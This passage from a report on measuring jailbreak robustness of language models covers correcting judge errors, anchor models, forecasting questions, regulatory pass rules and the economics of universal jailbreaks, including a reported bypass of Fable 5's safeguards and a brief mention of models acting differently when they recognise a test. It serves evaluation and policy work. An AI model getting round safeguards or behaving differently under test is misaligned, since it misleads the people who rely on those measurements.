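Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using the same number of human labels directly. Even with unlimited test responses, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of response helps only if the true ASR is between 6.3% and 93.7%. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, the range is 17% to 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

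The method in the last row of the table uses the judge to choose which responses people check. In a run of 400, people label all 55 flagged responses and find about 17 jailbreaks. They also label a random 145 of the 345 unflagged responses and find one or two, which scales up to about three in the whole unflagged group. The total is about 20 in 400, an ASR of 5%. The estimate is weakest for the unflagged group. Even if people found no jailbreaks among those 145, the rule of three would still allow a rate of about 2% in that group, which would add up to 1.8 points to the ASR.

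*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the judge's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision. For the fourth generation, this gives 13.75% × 31%, or 4.25%. The correction ignores missed jailbreaks, so its result equals the true ASR multiplied by the TPR. The four generations would therefore score 34%, 17%, 8.5% and 4.25%, which are too low but show the correct rate of improvement.

This correction works only if testers measure precision again for each generation, because precision falls from 85% to 31% over the series. Applying the first generation's precision to the fourth would give an estimate of 11.7%. A change in the TPR would also create a false trend. If the judge caught only 60% of the fourth generation's jailbreaks, the estimate would be 3%.

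### When one calibration set serves several models

The Rogan–Gladen correction has one big advantage over the more precise methods. If a judge's error rates are the same on every model, one calibration set is enough to correct every model's score, including the scores of old models whose responses nobody kept.

PPI can't do this. The judge and the human labels both give an ASR of 40% on the first generation, so a PPI correction based on that generation subtracts nothing and leaves the fourth generation at 13.75%. Lee and colleagues simulated this situation by changing the true rate in the calibration set while keeping the judge's error rates fixed. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased among the five estimators they compared.

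But the error rates often differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this case using exam questions with known answers. Language-model judges read two models' reasoning and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler compared correcting both models' scores with labels from only one, Qwen 2.5, to correcting each model's scores with its own labels. The table shows the results in biology with one of the judges, Mistral Large.

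| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its interval was far from the true value. The judge's TPR minus its FPR was 0.38 on Qwen but 0.09 on Gemma. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction when it must share labels across models, so switching estimators does not avoid the problem.

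Fiedler recommends reporting TPR minus FPR for each model, along with the difference between models. A large difference is a sign that a shared correction may distort the comparison, but the correction can also mislead when the difference is small. In maths, the difference was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

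The same thing could happen with jailbreaks. Suppose two generations both have a true ASR of 10%, but the judge's FPR falls from 10% on the older one to 6% on the newer one. The raw scores fall from 17.5% to 13.9%. If a forecaster corrects both scores with the judge's error rates on the older generation, the results are 10% and 5.2%. The correction increases the false relative improvement from 21% to 48%.

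Forecasters should therefore get some labels for every generation, but a small sample isn't enough. With 100 labelled harmless responses per model, the difference between two FPRs has a standard error of 3.8 points. Detecting a four-point change four times out of five would take about 700 such responses per model.

### Step 3: Link different dates with anchor models

Scores can also change because the test changed, and correcting for the judge does not fix this. To measure how much of a change comes from the test, testers can rerun an older model, called an anchor model, on each new version. The rerun is informative only if it uses the same requests, attacks, attempt budget and judge as the new models' test.

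Suppose an anchor scored 40% in last year's edition. This year's edition has stronger attacks, and the anchor scores 60% while a new model scores 30%. This year's two scores are directly comparable.

Converting the new model's score to last year's scale, so that it can be added to an older series, requires an extra assumption about how the new attacks change ASR. If they add 20 points to every model's ASR, the new model would have scored 10% last year. If they multiply every ASR by 1.5, it would have scored 20%. If they multiply the odds of success by the same factor for every model, it would have scored 16%. One anchor isn't enough to tell which assumption is right, but several anchors with different levels of robustness are.

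Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming, describes a more detailed version of the odds method. Testers build a bank of attacks and estimate each one's strength from how a range of models respond to it. The chance that a model resists an attack depends on the gap between the model's robustness and the attack's strength. Testers can score a new model with any selection of attacks from the bank, so they can retire old attacks and add new ones without starting a new series. They still have to run the new attacks on models that have already faced the old ones.

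Anchor scores are noisy too. In the example, with 200 independently drawn requests in each edition, the anchor's 20-point rise has a standard error of 4.9 points. Any error in that rise shifts every new model's linked score in the same direction, so adding more new models does not average it out. Using four anchors would halve the standard error if their errors were independent.

The anchor model must also stay unchanged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. Models with downloadable weights therefore make better anchors, although they may be much less robust than the closed models that forecasters care about most.

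If only the judge has changed, testers can usually run the new judge on saved responses. But attacks that stop as soon as the judge labels a response a success need a full rerun. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the judge in these attacks affects which responses exist, so a stricter judge would have let the attack continue and produce more.

Anchors can't detect errors that affect only new models. If a judge misreads the newest model's style, or that model behaves differently because it recognises the test, the anchor's score won't change. Only new human labels or a different kind of test can reveal such errors.

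### Step 4: Correct noisy predictors

Release dates need no correction, but capability scores and earlier ASRs do. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes two methods that forecasters can use without an accurate second measurement. Both require only an assumption about the variance of the noise.

In regression calibration, the forecaster shrinks each noisy score towards the average, using the formula for an expected retest score, and then fits the regression to the adjusted scores. With one predictor, this is equivalent to dividing the uncorrected slope by the reliability. In the earlier capability example, this corrects the slope from 0.4 to its true value of 0.5.

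Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) deliberately adds random noise to the scores to see how the slope changes. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* divides the method into two steps. The forecaster first refits the regression many times at each level of added noise and averages the slopes for that level. The forecaster then fits a curve through those averages and extends it back to the point where the scores would have no measurement error.

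| Variance of the noise, compared with the original | Average slope |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.286 |
| 2 times | 0.333 |
| The original scores | 0.400 |
| No noise, by extending a quadratic curve | 0.486 |

The answer falls slightly short of 0.5 because a quadratic curve doesn't have quite the right shape. SIMEX is more useful when the regression is too complicated for a simple formula. *A double SIMEX approach for bivariate random-effects meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that SIMEX can handle noise in the outcome and the predictor together.

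Both methods fail if the assumed noise is wrong. In the example, the true noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. Assuming 3 points would give a corrected slope of 0.43, and assuming 7 points would give 0.66. A forecaster who doesn't know how large the noise is should report the whole range of corrected slopes.

For a forecast that starts from another equally noisy score, the uncorrected slope is still the better one, as in the persistence example.

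### Step 5: Allow for selection

Correcting for the judge's errors does not remove the effect of luck on a result chosen for being extreme. The simplest remedy is to split the requests in half, pick the most robust model on one half and report its score on the other. With 400 requests and an ASR of 20%, this raises the standard error from 2.0 points to 2.8. When halving the data would leave too few requests, the m-out-of-N bootstrap described earlier for leaderboards estimates how much luck improved the winner's score.

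Partial pooling deals with a whole group of models together. It applies the retest formula to every score, but with a separate reliability for each:

reliability = variance of true differences / (variance of true differences + squared standard error of the score)

Partial pooling moves noisy scores further towards the group average than precise ones. Suppose a group of models has an average ASR of 10%, and their true ASRs have a standard deviation of 4 points. Two models in the group have a corrected ASR of 2%, one with a standard error of 4.4 points and the other with a standard error of 1.2. Partial pooling moves the first to 6.4% and the second to 2.7%.

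The choice of which models to group together can distort a trend. If a forecaster pulls scores from several years towards one overall average, the old models' scores fall, the new models' scores rise, and the trend understates real progress. The forecaster should instead pull each score towards the trend line's value for that model's date. A model with an entirely new kind of safeguard may not belong in the group.

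None of these methods can recover results that a developer never published. If a developer tested five versions and reported the best, a forecaster needs to know at least that there were five.

### Step 6: Carry the uncertainty into the forecast

The last step is to fit the trend and the judge's errors in one model. For the four generations, each with 400 responses, a simple version is

number flagged in generation t ~ Binomial(400, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θₜ)

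ln θₜ = a + b × t + eₜ

The first line describes how the judge turns the true ASR, θₜ, into a count of flagged responses. The second describes a true ASR that changes by a constant percentage per generation, apart from random differences eₜ between generations. The calibration set supplies a range of plausible values for the TPR and FPR. A forecast then takes four operations:

1. Draw a TPR, an FPR and a trend line that together fit both the human labels and the four scores.
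2. Extend the line to the future generation.
3. Add a random difference for that generation.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the results.

If all four generations share a calibration set, each repetition must draw one false positive rate and use it for all four. Drawing a separate rate for each generation would treat the shared error as if it were independent across generations and averaged out.

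*Global prevalence and epidemiological dynamics of bovine ephemeral fever*, a study of a cattle disease, took a similar approach. It repeatedly drew error rates for each type of diagnostic test, corrected each survey's result, and fitted one model to all the corrected results. Correcting first and fitting later is riskier at low ASRs. When the FPR is estimated from 100 labelled harmless responses, more than one in ten of its plausible values exceed the fourth generation's score of 13.75%. In those draws the corrected ASR is negative and has no logarithm. Discarding them would make the model look less robust than it is. Fitting the counts directly avoids this problem.

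The next table compares forecasts of the true ASR one and four generations ahead. The true values are what the ASR would be if it kept halving. The intervals are approximate and based on the assumption that errors are normal on the logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Generation 5 | Generation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Raw scores, constant percentage fall | 9.1% (6.9% to 12.0%) | 3.1% (1.8% to 5.3%) |
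| Raw scores, curve that levels off | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Corrected, 100 labelled harmless responses | 2.5% (0.6% to 9.7%) | 0.3% (0.03% to 3.3%) |
| Corrected, 1,000 labelled harmless responses | 2.5% (1.1% to 5.6%) | 0.3% (0.08% to 1.3%) |
| The same, if generations typically differ from the trend by 20% | 2.5% (0.8% to 7.7%) | 0.3% (0.04% to 2.3%) |

The raw forecast that assumes a constant percentage fall has narrow intervals, but they exclude the true value both times. By generation 8, the forecast is ten times the true value.

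The curve that levels off fits the raw scores perfectly, because each fall is exactly half the one before. It also predicts future scores correctly, since the raw score for generation 5 would be 11.9%. But the curve approaches 10% because that is the judge's FPR, so a forecaster would be wrong to treat this limit as the ASR that remains after defences stop improving.

The corrected forecasts are right on average but much less certain. With 100 labelled harmless responses, the interval for generation 5 still includes the raw forecast of 9.1%, and the estimated improvement per generation ranges from 30% to 64%. With 1,000 labels, that range narrows to 38–59%.

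Even the widest of these intervals is probably too narrow for a real forecast, because the model holds the judge's error rates, the test and the rate of progress constant. A forecaster can add a term for uncertain anchor links or let the FPR drift between generations, but four scores provide almost no information about the size of these effects, so the forecaster has to assume a size and show how the forecast depends on it. For times to a jailbreak, the model needs a different first line, based on survival analysis.

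### When correction does more harm than good

The main objection to these corrections is that they can add more random error than the bias they remove. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner, who showed that a Rogan–Gladen estimate can be further from the truth on average than the raw figure. The table shows when this happens for the illustrative judge. It gives the typical error of each score, combining bias and random error, with 400 test responses and 100 labels of each kind.

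| True ASR | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 7.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 5% | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |

At a true attack success rate (ASR) of 40%, the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out, so correcting the score only adds noise. At 5%, the correction halves the typical error. With a much better judge, the correction doesn't help at low ASRs either. If the judge's true positive rate were 0.95 and its false positive rate 0.02, the typical error at a true ASR of 10% would be about 2.1 points without the correction and 2.2 with it.

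The objection is weaker for trends. Corrected and uncorrected scores measure different quantities, so a forecaster comparing generations has to correct either all of them or none. In this series, the uncorrected scores fall by 26 points, while the true fall is 35.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the ASR and the judge's error rates together but keep the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias in exchange for less random error. In tests that included measuring how often a small model gave unsafe responses, the method cut the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence.

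The gains were largest with few labels. More data reduces the random error but not any bias from a wrong range, so the advantage eventually disappears. Under Shen and colleagues' formulas, an error in the FPR has 19 times the effect of an equal error in the TPR when the true ASR is 5%.

Sometimes no correction is trustworthy, either because the calibration responses differ from the test responses, as in the MLCommons benchmark, where the formula gives −42%, or because the observed score is so close to the FPR that the judge's flags could all be false. Epidemiologists faced the second problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed a survey in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people tested positive for antibodies. A test with an FPR of 1.5% would produce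 about 50 positives even if none of those people had ever been infected.

Researchers who analysed this survey reached quite different limits. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) lists a range of 0.7% to 1.8% from the survey's authors and 0.3% to 2.1% from a later analysis. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) gives 0.09% to 3.51%.

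In such cases it is better to publish the raw score with bounds than a single corrected figure. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in machines, did this with a range of FPRs for each group of recordings, such as 5% to 10% for clear ones and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard cases. For jailbreaks, suppose a forecaster trusts the TPR of 0.85 but knows only that the FPR is between 5% and 15% and may differ between models.

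| Generation | Observed ASR | Possible true ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% to 44% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 4% to 16% |
| 4 | 13.75% | 0% to 11% |

Leaving sampling error aside, the true ASR fell by at least 25 points between the first generation and the fourth, whatever each generation's FPR was. The ranges for the third and fourth overlap so much that the fourth could be less robust than the third.

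## How forecasters and policymakers should use noisy robustness results

A forecaster may want to predict whether a model will score below 5% on a jailbreak benchmark. A regulator may have to decide whether a model with such a score is robust enough to release. Both answers can change depending on which requests happen to be chosen for the benchmark, even if the judge grades every response correctly.

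### Forecasting a score and forecasting robustness

Suppose a model has a true attack success rate (ASR) of 6% and a tester uses 200 independent requests. The model scores below 5% if no more than nine attacks succeed, which happens about 23% of the time. If three organisations each run this test independently, the chance that at least one score is below 5% is 1 − (1 − 0.234)³, or about 55%. Even a forecaster who knew the true ASR exactly would therefore give very different probabilities for "below 5%" depending on whether the question is about the true ASR, the score on one test, or any of three scores.

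| Question | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Is the model's true ASR below 5%? | 0% |
| Will it score below 5% on the next test? | 23% |
| Will it score below 5% on at least one of three tests? | 55% |
| Will any of five such models, each tested three times, score below 5%? | 98% |

If the judge also made errors, with a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.02, the average score would be 7%, and the chance of scoring below 5% on a single test would fall from 23% to 10%.

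Forecasters don't know the true attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a forecaster's best guess for it is 6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which gives a 90% interval of 3.5% to 8.5%. A 200-request test adds a sampling error of about 1.7 points, which widens the 90% interval for the measured score to 2.3% to 9.7%. If the forecaster used the narrower interval for the score, the result would fall outside it about 27% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

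Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the ideal criteria for a successful attack, which they call an oracle, from the judge used in their place. Forecasting robustness, rather than the published score, means predicting the oracle's verdicts instead of the judge's. Nobody can observe the oracle's verdicts, so a forecasting question about true robustness has to be resolved with the best available substitute, such as a large test in which people check the judge's verdicts.

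### What existing forecasting questions ask

There seem to be few public forecasting questions about jailbreak robustness and no expert surveys with forecasts of ASR. One play-money prediction market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, lets people bet on when a leading open-weight model will resist both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In September 2025, its prices implied a 22% chance by the start of 2026, 51% by the start of 2027 and 83% by the start of 2030. Trading was thin, so these prices may reflect the guesses of only a handful of people.

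The market counts a model as reliable if it has been available for some time, no research papers show how to break it, and people broadly agree that it is hard to break. The model doesn't have to be perfect, and the market's description gives Linux and Chrome as examples of software that reliably withstands attacks. But the criteria don't specify which requests to test, how to judge the responses, or how many attempts an attacker gets. A paper that broke the model on 1% of requests may or may not count, and a model that few researchers tried to attack would pass more easily than a popular one.

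Another market, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, had a deadline of the end of 2024 and depended on endorsements from public figures with relevant expertise. The question's author was listed as one of them. "Solved" meant roughly that a company could offer a model with dangerous capabilities online and reliably expect users not to draw them out. One commenter noted that companies could ban anyone who attempts a jailbreak. That might satisfy the definition without making the model any harder to break.

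Expert judgment has an advantage over a fixed test because experts can take new attacks into account. But it can't detect gradual progress, such as a halving of the attack success rate from one year to the next.

### How to write a question that measures robustness

The table shows how a forecaster could make such a question precise. The details are illustrative.

| Part of the question | Example |
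|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of requests for which at least one attempt gets a usable harmful answer |
| Requests | 1,000 unpublished requests in named domains, with no near-duplicates |
| Model | The developer's most capable public model on 1 December 2027, with its usual safeguards |
| Attacks and attempt budget | A named set of attacks, with 100 attempts per request |
| Judge | A named version; people check every request it counts as broken and a random sample of the rest |
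| Anchor models | Two open-weight models from 2026, which the same tester reruns on the same test |
| Failed runs | The tester repeats them; the question is void if more than 2% of requests still lack a result |
| Which test counts | The first complete test by a named organisation, whatever its result |

With 1,000 requests instead of 200, a model with a true ASR of 6% would score below 5% only about 8% of the time.

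Anchor models let the forecaster avoid comparing tests from different dates. The forecaster can ask whether the new model's ASR will be less than half that of each anchor, rather than whether it will be below 5%. If the tester adds stronger attacks before the deadline, the tester also runs them on the anchors.

The rule for failed runs guards against cases like Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score of 3.2% came from runs that a spending limit had cut short. A forecasting question that counted unfinished runs as refusals would have resolved in favour of robustness.

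Forecasting questions about the time to a jailbreak need a rule for tests that end without one. For example, "How many hours will it take to find a universal jailbreak?" has no answer if nobody finds one. A better question is whether at least three of five experts, working separately for up to 20 hours each, will find a universal jailbreak. This question can be resolved even if all five fail, as long as no expert stops before 20 hours without succeeding.

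A precise forecasting question can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A question based on counting refusal phrases would be just as easy to resolve and could be almost as misleading.

### Decision rules for policymakers

Policymakers already use robustness results. The 40-fold comparison comes from a report that the UK government will use to inform policy decisions, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute's test results also help companies decide whether to deploy their models.

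A regulator who wants a true ASR below 5% should require the upper confidence bound to be below 5%, not just the score. The one-sided 95% bound is the highest true ASR that would produce the observed number of successful attacks or fewer at least 5% of the time. On 200 requests, a model passes with at most four successful attacks, a score of 2%. On 1,000 requests, it passes with at most 38, a score of 3.8%. The table shows how often different models would pass, assuming a perfect judge.

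| True ASR | Score below 5%, 200 requests | Upper bound below 5%, 200 requests | Upper bound below 5%, 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 3% | 92% | 28% | 94% |
| 6% | 23% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

With 200 requests, the stricter rule almost eliminates false reassurance, but it fails many models that are robust enough. A larger test avoids most of these mistaken failures. The rule also gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests, because it counts uncertainty against their models.

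The regulator also has to fix the number of tests in advance. A model with a true ASR of exactly 5% has a 2.6% chance of passing one 200-request test under the upper-bound rule, but a 7.7% chance of passing at least one of three. If the regulator allows three tries, a model should pass a test only if at most three attacks succeed, which brings the combined chance down to 2.7%. Developers should have to register tests before running them and report all the results. Otherwise, they could keep testing privately until a model passed by chance.

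Judge errors can undo these protections by failing models that should pass or passing models that should fail. If the judge's FPR is 2%, a model that never complies will score 2% on average and fail the 200-request rule 37% of the time. If the judge has no false positives but catches only 60% of jailbreaks, a model with a true ASR of 6% will pass 15% of the time instead of 0.6%. Regulators should therefore ask for the judge's error rates on each model and the number of human labels used to estimate them, then apply the limit to an upper bound corrected for those errors.

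Yu and colleagues recommend that reports call a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, because readers may think a probability describes safety in general. Only 34% of the 210 benchmarks in their review state which risks they cover.

### How to weigh false reassurance against false alarm

A 95% bound is a convention, and the right level of caution depends on what each mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that the true ASR is above the limit. Approving the model has an expected cost of P × the cost of false reassurance, and holding it back costs (1 − P) × the cost of a false alarm. Approval is the cheaper choice if

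P < cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of false reassurance)

If false reassurance is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the regulator should approve only when P is below 5%. If it is three times as harmful, the cut-off is 25%.

Suppose seven of 200 attacks succeed, a measured attack success rate of 3.5%. If the regulator considered every rate equally likely before the test, the probability that the true rate is above 5% is about 21%. The model would pass if the regulator considers wrongly passing a model three times as bad as wrongly failing one, but it would fail if the regulator considers it 19 times as bad. A regulator that has good reason to expect poor safeguards should start from a less favourable assumption, which would raise the 21%.

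A case from June 2026 suggests how much disruption a false alarm can cause. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

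This account comes from the company, which had a strong interest in calling the finding minor. If the account is right, the suspension left users without a model for almost three weeks over capabilities they could get elsewhere.

Anthropic reports that the fix, a new classifier, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A regulator who looked only at ASR would miss this increase, so developers should also report how often their safeguards block harmless requests. The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it is not an estimate of Fable 5's robustness to others.

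### What three US state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. New York and Illinois define this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Jailbreak tests matter under these laws mainly as evidence that a developer's safeguards would prevent such an incident.

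| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Confidence intervals, judge error rates or number of tests | Not required | Not required | Not required |

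The main section of California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A developer could meet this requirement by reporting a single attack success rate with no indication of its uncertainty. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, but the enacted section does not. A later analysis for the Assembly calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

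New York's requirements are similar, but the law (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the office that administers it consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore ask for intervals and judges' error rates without a new law.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted material and requires them to describe their methods. But auditors check whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, not whether its risk estimates are accurate. If a developer commits in its framework only to running a jailbreak test, it could use a poor judge and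 still pass the audit. If it commits to reporting an upper bound and having people check the judge, the auditor can verify that it did so.

Technical standards could have a similar effect in all three states. Each law requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If a standards body published rules for reporting uncertainty in jailbreak tests, developers would have to address them.

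The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption would probably protect a developer that published one lucky score, but a developer that ran ten tests and published only the best would have a harder time claiming good faith.

### Does the average matter if one jailbreak is enough?

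Some critics of average attack success rates argue that attackers need only one method that works, no matter how many others fail. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, and his team has broken every system it tested.

Two hypothetical models face an attacker who needs answers to 20 harmful questions. Model A completely resists 999 of 1,000 known attacks, but the remaining one always works. Every attempt on model B has an independent 2% chance of success, whatever the attack.

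| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | 0.1% | 2% |
| Average attempts for the first attacker | about 520 | about 1,000 |
| Attempts for someone who learns the first attacker's method | 20 | about 1,000 |

Model A is 20 times as robust as model B by average ASR, but the first attacker needs only about half as many attempts to get all 20 answers from model A as from model B. Anyone who later learns the method needs one attempt per question on model A. A regulator worried about a method spreading online should therefore prefer model B.

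The worst-case argument is stronger when there are many attackers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours and the chance of success was constant, the rule of three would give an average search time of at least 1,000 hours. Even if the average were 10,000 hours, 100,000 people who each tried for one hour would find about ten universal jailbreaks. Anthropic expects that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

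If experts can break every system, a rule that fails any model with a known jailbreak will fail them all, so it can't distinguish a model that takes 10 minutes to break from one that takes 7 hours. Anthropic objects on practical grounds that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic's stated aim is to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that succeed. With monitoring, the number of attempts an attacker needs directly affects safety. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 0.5% chance that the developer permanently closes the attacker's account. The first attacker would get all 20 answers from model A about 20% of the time and from model B about 1% of the time. Someone who already knew the method for model A would always succeed, because they would never fail an attempt.

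The delay before a jailbreak is also more valuable if the developer can fix the problem quickly. If attackers take 60 days to find a new universal jailbreak after each fix, a developer that blocks each one within 3 days leaves its model exposed about 5% of the time, compared with a third of the time for a developer that takes 30 days. This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. According to the summary of his talk, Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

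Jailbreaks differ in how much harm they allow, and neither their number nor their price measures this. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction with evidence or an established standard. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, based on how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that gives no new capability gets the lowest level regardless of the other three factors.

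Severity ratings can create a false trend in robustness. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would rate higher if no other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it. As ordinary tools improve, the same jailbreaks will get lower ratings even if safeguards stay the same. The number of severe jailbreaks per year could therefore fall without any gain in robustness, although each jailbreak would add less risk than before.

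The right measure depends on the decision. When deciding whether to allow the release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, regulators should give most weight to whether skilled testers found a universal jailbreak and how long they searched. A developer planning its monitoring needs to know how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak and to reuse it. Average attack success rate (ASR) is more useful for checking whether an update weakened the safeguards. It is also more useful for estimating how often ordinary users will get harmful answers, provided the analyst weights each kind of request by how common it is.
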